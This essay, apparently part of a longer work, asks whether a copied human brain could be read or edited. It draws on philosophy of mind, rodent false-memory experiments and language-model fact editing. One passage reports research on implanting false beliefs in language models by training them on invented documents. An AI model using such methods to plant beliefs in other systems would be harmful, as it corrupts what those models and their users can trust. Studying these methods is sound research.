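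Dennett doubts that brains store beliefs one by one, partly because there are too many of them. He believes that salt is not sugar, that it isn't green, that it is good on eggs, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant, and he could list more beliefs about salt indefinitely. Perhaps the brain stores a core of a hundred thousand beliefs and works out the rest when it needs them. But the mechanism that works them out must have information about which beliefs bear on which questions. If the brain stores that information as sentences too, it needs another mechanism to look them up, and so on without end. Dennett concludes that brains must hold at least some information in a form that isn't like writing.

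Beliefs also depend on each other. Suppose a scientist could write "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. When a friend asks about his family, Tom mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother, or insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Either way, he doesn't really believe that he has a brother. To give him that belief, the scientist would have to add many others that fit with it. Dennett still uses this example in *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, where he argues that the brain can't store beliefs as a library of sentences.

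The same problem affects reading. If the observer found the equivalent of "Rufus bit the postman" in Marta's brain, it might be only a phrase that had stuck in her head. Dennett, for example, remembers Chekhov's line that Balzac was married in Berditchev. He would repeat it if someone offered him money to say where the wedding took place, but he doesn't count it among his beliefs.

Dennett thinks brain writing is more plausible for judgements, the thoughts that occur to people one at a time. But a judgement may not reveal a belief. If Sam's dying thought is that he fathered a great artist, he may be deceiving himself. Dennett begins to wonder whether there is any fact about what Sam believes.

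*Beliefs and sentences in the head* defends the view he doubts, that beliefs are sentences in the brain. It argues that beliefs are brain states, that people draw inferences from them, and that only things with the structure of sentences can take part in inferences. The argument might hold for the beliefs Marta is reasoning with at a given moment, but it doesn't follow that she stores a separate sentence for everything she believes.

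A brain could also use a code that an outsider can't work out from a few examples. Dennett imagines a row of nine light bulbs, which can make 2⁹ = 512 patterns and so can represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who has learned a few can work out the rest. If the numbers are assigned at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but an outsider has to learn each pattern separately. If a brain used a random code, the observer would need a separate anchor for every belief. Marta's brain probably uses a more regular code. Horikawa's decoder could describe videos that he had not used to train it, which would hardly be possible if human brains used random codes.

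### Twin Earth

An observer might find the physical state that is Marta's belief and still not know what it is about. Putnam (1975) argued in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that a speaker's internal state doesn't settle what her words refer to.

Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different liquid. This liquid looks and tastes like water but has a complicated chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Even so, he argued, people on Earth used the word "water" for H₂O and people on Twin Earth used it for XYZ.

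The example is flawed because human bodies are mostly water, which makes an exact double on Twin Earth impossible. Putnam's second example avoids this problem. The argument, extended from words to beliefs, runs as follows.

1. Putnam can't tell an elm from a beech. On a second Twin Earth, people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms, and a man there is Putnam's double, molecule for molecule.
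2. Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms, as it does for other speakers of his language. His double's word "elm" refers to beeches.
3. So two physically identical people can mean different things by the same word.
4. People usually express their beliefs in words. If both men sincerely say "That's an elm", they believe different things.
5. So the physical state of a person's body, including the brain, doesn't settle what the person believes.

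Putnam argued for the third step. He called it absurd to think that the two men's psychological states differ at all, though he used "psychological state" in a narrow sense that excludes anything outside the person. Other philosophers took the further steps.

Now suppose Marta has a double too, who grew up with a terrier exactly like Rufus. Each woman remembers her own dog. Their brains are identical, so an observer with a copy of either could tell that the memory is of a brown terrier called Rufus, but not which of the two dogs it is. Running the copies wouldn't help, since both would give the same answers.

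People who accept the argument disagree about which outside facts matter. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks they include how other people use a word. Davidson discusses Burge's example of arthritis, which fitted his own case because he used to think that only calcium deposits could cause the disease. According to Burge, Davidson's beliefs were still about arthritis as doctors define it. If his community had used the word differently, they would have been about a different disease, even if his brain had been the same. Davidson disagrees. He points out that anyone reporting Davidson's belief to a distant doctor would have to add that he had an odd idea of arthritis, which suggests that the simple report was not quite right.

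### Swampman

Donald Davidson told a more extreme story in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a lecture he gave in 1986. His argument has roughly these steps.

1. Lightning destroys Davidson's body as he stands in a swamp. By pure coincidence it also turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles.
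2. To remember a house, or to mean anything by the word "house", a creature needs the right kind of causal history, which connects its thoughts and words to things in the world.
3. Swampman has only just come into existence, so it has no such history.
4. So it doesn't remember the house or mean anything by the sounds it makes, and it has no thoughts.
5. Davidson did have thoughts. So of two physically identical beings, one can have thoughts and the other none.

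The second step is the controversial one. Davidson supports it by considering how anyone finds out what a speaker means. If someone accepts a sentence when he sees the moon, and only then, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks all language and thought must start from direct causal connections with some things in the world.

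A reader who commented on Language Log's *Retraction Watch* aptly compared Swampman to a handful of dice rolled over and over. One roll may match the reader's phone number, but that roll doesn't embody any knowledge of it. Another reader thought Swampman clearly knows the names of Davidson's friends, although it never learned them.

Davidson allows that thoughts are in the head even though they depend on causes outside it. He compares them to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin that only the sun can cause. Skin in exactly the same condition from another cause wouldn't be sunburned, and a scientist who could examine only the skin couldn't tell the difference. Davidson rejects this comparison as an account of how people know their own minds, but it fits the observer of a copied brain much better, because she examines the tissue from outside.

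Davidson also says that an artificial creature could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history. A copy of Marta's brain is in a better position than Swampman because its resemblance to her brain comes from copying, not chance. His argument therefore implies that the observer should also find out where the file came from, not that the file is meaningless.

### Keeping content inside the head

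Some philosophers reply that the doubles share a kind of content, called narrow content, which depends only on what is inside them. Both Putnam and his double think of an elm as a large tree that they can't distinguish from a beech, and they would reason and behave in the same way. Jerry Fodor argued that psychologists should study only such inner states. He later treated narrow content as a rule that gives ordinary content once someone specifies the surroundings. If N is the narrow content of the thought that both men express with "elm", then

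N(Earth) = elms and N(Twin Earth) = beeches.

This would suit the observer, who could work out N from the brain and then look up the surroundings. But N is hard to state in words, because the words would have ordinary content of their own. One might also doubt that N is content at all, since by itself it isn't about elms or beeches. Stephen Stich went further and concluded that scientists should stop talking about beliefs. Davidson can imagine a science of behaviour without beliefs and desires, but he can't see what would be interesting about it.

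John Searle rejects an earlier step in the argument. He thinks ordinary beliefs are entirely in the head, so he would not accept that the doubles differ in the way Burge and Davidson suppose. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems to. Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. An observer could leave out such a footnote when predicting which glass Marta will pick up, but would need it to know which dog she remembers.

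### Function and structure

Other theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state does. If that means its present role in the brain and in behaviour, then physical duplicates in the same surroundings have the same content, and Swampman has thoughts as soon as it exists. On this view, an observer who understood every mechanism in the copy would have most of what she needed to work out what its states mean.

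Other philosophers use "function" to mean the job that a state has because of its history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Teleosemantics is the theory that mental states get their content from functions of this kind, which come from evolution and learning. Ruth Millikan, the theory's best-known defender, takes up Davidson's story in *On Swampkinds*. Swampman has no such history, so on this theory its states have no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal poll of its author's colleagues, in which this conclusion was the most important reason for rejecting teleosemantics.

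If teleosemantics is true, the observer can't read a state's function directly from the tissue, just as she couldn't tell from a stone's shape whether someone made it as a doorstop. But she can often infer it. A complicated mechanism that tracks faces is very unlikely to have arisen by chance, so she can reasonably assume it exists because it tracks faces.

Content might instead come from a structural match between the brain and the world, as a map represents a town because the points on it are arranged like the streets. The place cells Seung discussed are a natural example. Physical duplicates share all their internal structure, so Swampman would have a map of Davidson's house. But one structure can match many things, which is also a problem for the map Seung hoped to recover from a rat's brain. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this objection, that given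 enough objects, one can always define relations among them that match any chosen structure. Defenders of structural theories therefore have to say which relations count, and the obvious candidates are the causal ones Davidson emphasised.

The simplest reply to Swampman is that Davidson is wrong about it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses "Swampman intuitionists", who think that a chance duplicate would have thoughts like anyone else's. The paper proposes a compromise in which a structure can have content only if it continues to exist for a suitable causal reason. A structure that began by accident could perhaps meet that condition later. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the story fails on its own terms because Davidson ignored the effects of Swampman's sudden appearance in a different place.

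It seems unwise to rely heavily on a case this strange, since people's reactions to it differ so sharply. Twin Earth is harder to dismiss, because an ordinary example supports the same point. Two people with the same mental picture of a brown terrier might be thinking of different dogs.

### Could several readings fit everything?

The observer might also collect all the outside facts. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that even this would not settle what anyone means. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist studying a language with no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean attached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is.

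The linguist can't just point and ask, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part of one. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "the same as". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers will also fit "rabbit part". Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that there was no further fact about which manual was right.

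By this argument, Marta's brain could be read as remembering a terrier or as remembering attached parts of a terrier, and both readings would fit. Archaeologists don't face quite this problem with Linear A, since nobody doubts that its scribes meant something definite. Dennett, like Quine, thinks the content of a brain's states is indeterminate if two translations of them make no difference to behaviour.

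Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, suggested a reply in 1975 based on how words combine. Suppose Rufus was brown with one white paw. If "terrier" meant an attached part of a terrier, the paw would be a white terrier, so Marta should agree that there was a white terrier in the room, but she wouldn't. A defender of the odd translation could say that "white" means "part of a white animal" when it goes with "terrier". But Marta also applies "white" to paper and snow, so the word would need a different meaning there.

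The copy should help, because it contains more than Marta's dispositions to speak. If the same pattern of cells responds to the colour of paper, snow and dogs, it would be unreasonable to give that pattern several meanings just to keep an odd translation. The observer could also check whether Marta's brain keeps track of Rufus as one lasting thing when he goes behind a sofa. Quine could answer that these are only more physical facts, and that an ingenious enough translator could make an odd translation fit them too. He may be right that no evidence strictly rules out every rival, but the same is true of most scientific theories, and scientists reasonably prefer the theory that needs fewer special adjustments.

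Dennett's example of Sam is more worrying than the rabbit-parts example because ordinary people could disagree about whether Sam believes his son is talented, and both readings are simple. In a case like this, the best reading of a copy of Sam's brain might be that his belief is not definite.

### Mary and the tomato

Suppose the observer overcomes all this and knows everything Marta believes, including that Rufus smelled of wet wool. If the observer was born without a sense of smell, she may still not know what it is like to remember that smell.

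In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson told a similar story about colour, recounted in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white laboratory. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Then she sees a red tomato. Jackson argued as follows.

1. Before she sees the tomato, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
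2. When she sees it, she learns a new fact, which is what seeing red is like.
3. So some facts are not physical.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions in the argument. One is that Mary gains information, but she might gain only an ability or an acquaintance with red. Another is that the information is new, but she might already have known it in a different form.

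David Lewis rejected the second step. In *What Experience Teaches*, he argued that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it (Lewis 1988). He compared Mary to a simple machine that recognises patterns with templates, and can make a template only from a pattern it has been shown. If someone gives it a full description of a new pattern, it has all the information but can't recognise the pattern. Lewis did not claim that Mary learns no facts when she leaves the room. Schwarz points out that critics often misread him on this, and thinks Lewis probably used "information" to mean whatever rules out some way the world might have been.

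Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, think Mary does gain knowledge of a fact, but only because she is now acquainted with red. Dennett argued that someone who really knew every physical fact would learn nothing. He suggested that if someone tried to trick Mary with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly how her brain should respond to yellow. Jackson himself later gave up his conclusion.

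On every view except Dennett's, the observer who can't smell is missing something, even after she has decoded every belief. If Jackson's original argument was sound, she is missing a fact that no structural copy could contain. If Lewis was right, the copy may contain every fact about the smell, and what she lacks is a set of memories and abilities that a surgeon could give her by changing her own brain, without adding anything to the copy.

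Lewis's reply seems more helpful here because it explains why reading a description of a smell never feels like smelling it, without requiring any facts beyond the physical ones. But she may lack more than an ability. If she smelled wet wool for the first time, she would probably say "So that's what it was like for Marta", which sounds as if she has discovered a fact. An observer with a normal sense of smell could imagine the smell as soon as she decoded the belief. She would still be assuming that Marta's experience was like her own, but she could support that assumption by comparing their brains.

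### Adding the body, the surroundings and the past

The positions differ most over what an observer could know if someone gave her the brain and nothing else.

| Position | What she could know from the brain alone | What the body, surroundings and history would add |
|---|---|---|
| Content is a state's present role (some functionalists) | Most of what Marta believes | What her senses detect and her movements affect |
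| Content is narrow (Fodor) | How Marta thinks of each thing | Which things she is thinking of |
| Reference depends on the world (Putnam) | How she would use her words | What her words refer to |
| Thought needs a causal history (Davidson) | The physical states that are her thoughts | What makes them thoughts, and what they are about |
| Content is a historical function (Millikan) | What each mechanism does now | What each mechanism is for |
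| Content is a structural match | How the things she represents are related | What those things are |
| Translation is indeterminate (Quine) | Many readings that fit | More evidence, but never a single correct reading |
| Experience involves non-physical facts (early Jackson) | All the physical facts about her brain | More physical facts, but not what her experience is like |
| Knowing an experience is an ability (Lewis) | The facts about her experience | More facts, but no ability to imagine it |

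The observer needs only a few outside facts to answer most questions about Marta. She can begin interpreting the brain's states from their links to the body's senses and muscles. If she knows that the brain came from a woman who grew up on Earth, she can be confident that Marta's word "elm" refers to elms. To find out which terrier Marta remembers, she might need only an old photograph and the family's address. But an observer without a sense of smell would still have no idea what the dog smelled like.

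## Could a mind be edited without being understood?

An observer might be able to change Marta's brain states without knowing what any of them are about. Anaesthetists routinely alter patients' mental states without reading them, although this isn't editing. How much an observer must understand to make an edit depends mainly on how she picks out what she wants to change.

An observer who makes a broad change to a brain has little choice over what it alters in the mind. A drug acts on every cell with the right receptor, and a surgeon who removes a region takes out whatever it holds. In 1953 William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) recounts that Molaison could no longer form new memories of events and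 also lost memories from the years before the operation. Scoville had no way to choose which memories Molaison lost.

She might also pick out cells by when they were active, if somebody had marked them during the event she cares about. Neuroscientists have worked with marked cells in mice for more than a decade. Or she might specify the change by its content, for example that Marta should believe Rufus was black, along with whatever follows from that. The best evidence on this kind of change comes from language models.

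### Giving a mouse a false fear

A neuron that has just been active briefly switches on a gene called c-fos. Researchers have bred mice in which this switch also turns on a second gene, which a virus delivers to one chosen part of the brain. The second gene makes a channel that opens in blue light and causes the neuron to fire. Doxycycline, an antibiotic given in the mouse's food, blocks the link between the two genes. If the researchers remove the drug during an experience, the cells active at the time become sensitive to light, and restoring the drug prevents more cells from becoming sensitive.

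In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) used this method on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.

1. A mouse without the drug explored a harmless box, A, and the cells that were active there became sensitive to light.
2. The next day, back on the drug, the mouse received shocks to its feet in a different box, B. Meanwhile blue light made the cells from box A fire.
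3. Over the following two days, the researchers put the mouse back in box A and also in a new box, C, and measured how much it froze, as frightened mice do.

The eight mice in this group froze in box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, but not in box C. Six control mice, whose marked cells glowed but didn't respond to light, didn't show this effect. In a second experiment, the mice had already visited box C before the shocks, and they still froze only in A. When the researchers marked the cells from box C instead, the mice froze in C and not in A. Other mice avoided whichever of two chambers the researchers had marked.

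Ramirez and colleagues didn't know what any of the cells represented. They identified the mouse's memory of box A by when it formed, marking the cells that were active then so they could find them again later. But they knew what had happened to the mouse, and they added an association to a memory it already had. They could not have used the light to give it a memory of a box it had never seen.

The researchers also needed to know which brain region to mark cells in. In the dentate gyrus, the groups of cells activated by two different boxes overlap by only about 1%. In CA1, a neighbouring region, the overlap was 30%, and the same procedure produced no false fear. The researchers suggest that CA1 may rely more on when its cells fire than on which ones do, in which case making them all fire together would lose the information.

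Creating the false memory also affected the mice's real memory of the shocks. Mice that received the light during the shocks froze less in box B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that did not. The two memories seem to have competed as they formed.

More recent work makes it less clear what the light does. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (2023 preprint, current version December 2025), Jou, Hurtado and colleagues recorded CA1 while stimulating marked cells. Unmarked cells also changed their firing, but place cells kept responding to their usual locations and pairs of cells kept their usual firing relationships. The network adjusted to the stimulation instead of just playing back the pattern the researchers imposed. So an experimenter who finds the right cells can trigger a memory without knowing how the rest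 of the network will respond.

The evidence is also narrow. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a March 2026 review, the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories. Freezing is easy to measure, but it reveals little about what else the mouse remembers. An observer who saw Marta's copy become tense at the sight of a brown dog would know about as much as these experimenters do.

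### Switching a fear off and on

A memory's strength may be easier to change than its content. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi, Fox and colleagues tested this in rats by altering the synapses that carry a warning signal to the amygdala, a region essential for learned fear.

The researchers made the nerve fibres that carry sound to the rats' amygdala sensitive to light, so that light there could take the place of a tone. They did this before any training, rather than marking cells during an event. Then they repeatedly paired the light with a shock. The rats had previously learned to press a lever for a reward, and after the pairing they pressed it much less often whenever the light came on.

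The researchers then gave 12 of these rats 900 flashes, one per second, a pattern that weakens synapses (long-term depression, or LTD). A day later, the light no longer disturbed the rats' lever pressing. Next, they gave the rats five bursts of 100 very rapid flashes, a pattern that strengthens synapses (long-term potentiation, or LTP), and a day later the fear was back. They removed and restored the fear once more in the same way.

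Strengthening the same synapses with rapid flashes did not frighten two small groups of rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. The flashes could switch off and on what other rats had learned, but couldn't create it. Nabavi and colleagues think the learning may have strengthened only the connections to certain cells, perhaps those that also responded to the shock, or made other changes elsewhere.

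A later study in mice, *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, found that weakening these inputs a day after training reduced fear of a tone for up to 14 days but did not affect fear of the place where the training happened. That is fairly close to editing, since it reduced the effect of one part of a bad experience without changing another.

Rats can also lose a fear in the ordinary way, if the signal keeps coming without a shock. When Nabavi and colleagues strengthened the synapses of these rats, the fear did not return. Two rats could therefore both show no fear of the light, although one had weakened synapses and the other had learned that the light was now safe. An experimenter who watched only the lever could not tell them apart, but strengthening their synapses would affect them differently.

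### A smell the mouse had never met

In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) came closer to writing a memory from nothing. Mice can learn that a smell predicts something good or bad. The researchers replaced both the smell and the outcome with light.

In place of a real smell, the researchers stimulated a single glomerulus, a small cluster where the fibres from one type of smell receptor meet. This one responds to acetophenone, which smells rather like oranges. In place of a real outcome, they stimulated one of two sets of fibres that enter the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward. One set makes an experience unpleasant and the other makes it pleasant. After pairing the two kinds of stimulation several times, the researchers gave the mice a choice between real smells. Dance's *How Manipulating Rodent Memories Can Elucidate Neurological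 Function* describes the test as a box with acetophenone at one end and carvone, which smells of spice, at the other. Although the mice had never smelled acetophenone before, they approached or avoided it depending on which fibres the researchers had stimulated.

The effect depended on pairing the two stimulations and, as with natural memories of this kind, on the amygdala. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* calls the mice's recall indistinguishable from recall of a natural memory. That may be true of what the researchers measured, but the mice could only walk towards a smell, not report whether they seemed to remember anything.

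Vetere and colleagues imitated an experience at two points where the wiring is much the same in every mouse. The mouse's brain then stored the memory, so they did not have to find or alter the synapses that would hold it. This suggests that the observer could make Marta's copy dislike the smell of oranges if she knew which fibres carry that smell and which ones make an experience unpleasant. She could learn both from studies of other people. But the method would not work for the thought that Rufus was black, because no fibre that is the same in everyone carries that thought.

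### Marks that the copy doesn't have

Nobody marked Marta's cells when she was six, and the changes that learning left in her brain don't show when they were made. The brain's own marks of recent activity soon fade. In the experiment with the boxes, the c-Fos protein from a mouse's first visit had broken down by the next day. A copy accurate to the molecule might therefore show which cells Marta used in the hours before the scan, but not which ones she used on the afternoon Rufus bit the postman.

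Marking cells during an experience can help researchers recover the memory later. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers marked cells while 17-day-old mice explored a box. Mice normally forget such early experiences. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers made the marked cells fire while giving shocks in a different box. The mice then froze in the box from their infancy, so the memory had become accessible again. Somebody who had marked Marta's cells during a childhood experience could perhaps restore her access to a memory of it that she can no longer recall.

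With a running copy, the observer could mark cells herself. She could ask the copy about Rufus, list the cells that fired, and leave out those that also fired when she asked about a neighbour's terrier. She could then use the remaining cells to locate the memory without a decoder. This would be less reliable than the marking in the mouse experiments, because she would be marking cells during recall, many years after the event, and some of them might only be needed to say the name. She would also miss anything the copy couldn't recall when asked.

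Even if the observer knew where a memory was stored, she wouldn't know how to change its content. She could weaken the marked synapses or link the marked cells to something unpleasant, as the experimenters did with mice and rats. But to turn a remembered brown dog black, she would need to know which change to those cells would alter the color.

### Rewriting a fact in a language model

A language model is a good place to test changes specified by content, because researchers know every weight and can question the changed model in plain English. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to change a model so that it would place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

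To find where the model retrieves the fact, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and saved all its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tower's name, so that it was unlikely to answer "Seattle". Finally they repeated the noisy run but restored one of the saved activations. The importance of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle with the activation restored) − P(Seattle without it),

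where P is the probability the model gives to the word. Averaged over 1,000 facts, some of the largest effects came in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from one type of component, a block of weights that processes each token separately.

Meng and colleagues treated part of this block as a memory that looks things up. It is a table of weights, W. When a list of numbers k that stands for the Space Needle comes in, the table produces another list, Wk, that carries what the model knows about the tower. They wanted it to produce a new list, v, that would lead to "Paris". The smallest suitable change is

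W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. C is computed from a sample of Wikipedia and describes the inputs the block usually receives, so that the edit can disturb them as little as possible. For any other subject, with input q, the output changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. If (C⁻¹k)ᵀq is zero, the output stays the same. Subjects whose inputs resemble the Space Needle's are more likely to change with it, so an editor should check them first.

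The researchers did not know how the model represents "in Paris" as a list of numbers, so they had a computer find one by guided trial and error. It searched for a list, v, that made the model answer "Paris" while leaving its answers to "The Space Needle is a" mostly unchanged. The method still required some understanding of where and how to write the list into the model.

They tested it on 2,000 facts in a model called GPT-J, replacing each with a false claim, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. For comparison, they also trained one layer of the model on each false claim.

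| | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the question is reworded | Still prefers the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Simple training | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Meng and colleagues' edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Simple training changed the fact but damaged most of the neighbouring facts. The more careful edit nearly always worked and did far less damage, but later tests showed that it was less complete than it first appeared.

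### Editing in the wrong place

If this method worked because the researchers had found where the model stores a fact, it should work best on facts stored in the layer they edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact in the same way, then tried to edit it at several layers.

Knowing where the tracing placed a fact barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, because some layers are better to edit, whatever the fact. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that Meng and colleagues normally used, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change. Many facts seemed to be in much earlier or later layers, but editing the usual layer still changed them.

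Perhaps the edit adds something that overrides the old fact instead of replacing it where it is stored. Hase and colleagues did find some connection between tracing results and editing success when they changed the editing task to closely resemble the tracing procedure, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

An observer may therefore be able to edit a mind without finding the original trace, but a successful edit does not necessarily reveal where a memory is stored. If she changes some synapses and the copy starts to say that Rufus was black, she has found a place from which she can control the answer. The original memory that Rufus was brown may still be stored elsewhere in the brain.

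### What follows from a changed belief

A person who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would also conclude that it was in France and stop expecting to see it on a trip to Seattle. As in Dennett's example of the brother in Cleveland, a new belief counts for little unless related beliefs change too.

The edits to language models mostly fail this test. Meng and colleagues noticed that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an editor has to change both. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) collected 5,000 edits along with questions about what followed from them. The leading methods did not change the model's related knowledge consistently. Telling the model the new fact at the start of the conversation worked better than rewriting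 its weights.

Some of the early success also depended on how researchers tested the edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) points out that many tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, which made its task much easier. When the model had to produce the whole answer alone, average success was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The editing methods failed badly after about a thousand edits in a row.

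Training a language model on documents that assert a false claim seems to implant the claim better than editing the model's weights directly. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues trained models on many invented documents that treated a false claim as true. They then asked the models questions several steps removed from the claim, challenged them about it, and looked at how they represented it. The trained models often treated the claim much like something they really knew, while models with directly edited weights did not. Under questioning, the trained models still tended to abandon claims that contradicted basic facts about the world.

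This resembles what Vetere and colleagues did with mice. In both cases the experimenters supplied something like an experience and let the learner store it, so they did not need to know how it stores things. The observer could try the same with Marta's copy by showing it forged photographs of a black terrier. But the copy would also remember seeing the photographs, and it might conclude that its memory was bad or that the photographs were fake.

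When Gurnee and colleagues swapped soccer for rugby inside a model, the change lasted for only one run because they altered the model's activity, not its weights. Making such a swap permanent, with all its consequences, is harder.

Removing a belief is harder still. Suppose the observer deletes Marta's memory of Rufus biting the postman. Marta still remembers her mother apologising to the postman and paying for a new pair of trousers, so she may work out that Rufus bit him. To prevent this, the observer would have to remove those memories too, and then the memories of whatever they explain. At some point the observer would be changing more of Marta's childhood memories than she wanted to.

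### Change, test and restore

Because the observer can restore a saved copy, she can change something, see what happens, and go back if she doesn't like the result. With enough attempts, she might find a good edit without understanding why it works.

People who write about emulations have long expected that a mind could be edited without being understood. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describes a society of emulations whose makers copied brains without understanding them. He allows for modest adjustments, found by trial and error, but not for thorough redesign. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggests adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. He thinks such work would be much easier in software than in living brains, because every part of the brain would be directly accessible and controlled experiments would be simple to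 run.

Both proposals mostly concern broad changes, such as making a worker calmer or more loyal. These are much larger targets than a particular memory, and success is easy to recognise. The usual objection is that nearly all random changes to a complicated working system do harm or do nothing. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors in their chip, for example, most of the changes either stopped every game or made no visible difference.

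Suppose the observer has narrowed the colour of Rufus to 1,000 synapses, each of which could be either weak or strong. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to try. But if she can measure how close each attempt comes, for example by how strongly the copy leans towards saying "black", she can change one synapse at a time and keep the changes that help. If the synapses act roughly independently, that takes about a thousand attempts. Meng and colleagues used a faster form of guided search to find their v.

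So the objection rules out blind guessing but not a search with good feedback. But the feedback has to measure the right thing. A search that rewards the word "black" may find a copy that calls every dog black, or one that says "black" whenever anyone mentions a colour. The observer has to add tests to exclude such copies, and she can only test for the errors she thinks of.

### The side effects nobody looked for

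Tests of edited language models have missed damage caused by the edits. Meng and colleagues first checked their edits on an established set of questions that paired each changed fact with an unrelated one, and simple training looked harmless. A smaller model, GPT-2 XL, answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before the change and 23.2% after it. They then built a new test that asked about similar subjects, such as other physicists after an edit about Pierre Curie. On that test, the model favored the right answer 78.1% of the time before the change and 40.4% after it. The damage was mostly to facts close to the edited one, which the older questions didn't cover.

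Asking more questions helps, but only slowly. Suppose the observer picks n questions at random from a large stock, and the edited copy answers all of them as the original would. If the edit had changed the answers to a fraction p of the stock, the chance of getting n matching answers would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 10,000 matching answers, she can be 95% confident only that the edit affected fewer than about 0.03% of the questions. In a stock of a million, that could still be nearly 300. The calculation also doesn't cover questions outside the stock, such as how Marta would react to news she hasn't heard yet.

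The observer could try to avoid choosing questions by running the original and edited copies side by side, with the same inputs and simulated noise, and comparing every cell. This would reveal that something had changed. But brains are probably chaotic, so a few spikes that differ at the start could soon lead to differences almost everywhere, and most of these might have no effect on what Marta believes or feels. The observer would have to decode the differences to tell which ones matter.

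An explanation of how the edited part works would help more than another thousand questions, because she would know where to look. The formula for changing a language model's weights does this on a small scale, by showing that an edit may also change subjects with similar inputs, but nobody has a comparable formula for the cortex.

### The copies used for testing

If the running copy of Marta has experiences, each test happens to someone. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. Ten thousand ten-minute tests would take up about 69 days of the copy's life, and in many of them she might be confused or terrified because an edit had gone wrong.

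Restoring the saved state doesn't obviously make up for this. The restored copy doesn't remember the bad trial, but the trial still happened, and the copy that went through it is gone. Marta's consent to the scan also doesn't establish what the copies would agree to. Bostrom expects ethical objections to slow this kind of research, particularly research on changing motives.

Sandberg points out that researchers could in principle give an emulation perfect painkillers by blocking the output of its pain system, but only if they know what is involved in pain. The painkillers would not block an undiscovered source of suffering, and a copy with a damaged ability to complain may give no sign of it. An observer who uses trial and error because she doesn't understand the brain still needs some understanding of it to be sure that the trials are humane.

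### How much an editor has to know

To make a broad change, the observer needs to know little more than what the same drug or operation did to other people. To change a memory through marked cells, she needs to know when the event happened or what brings it to mind. She also needs to know which regions store different experiences in different cells, since the same procedure worked in the dentate gyrus and failed in CA1. If she only wants to make the memory stronger, weaker, or more or less frightening, she doesn't need to decode what the cells represent.

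To change a belief, the observer has to know what follows from it. That mostly requires knowing about dogs, postmen and Marta's family, so someone who knew Marta well might be better at it than a neuroscientist. The observer may be able to change the belief by teaching the copy, without knowing how the brain stores it. Changing it directly, so that the copy has no memory of a lesson, probably does require that knowledge, and nobody can yet make direct changes reliably, even in language models.

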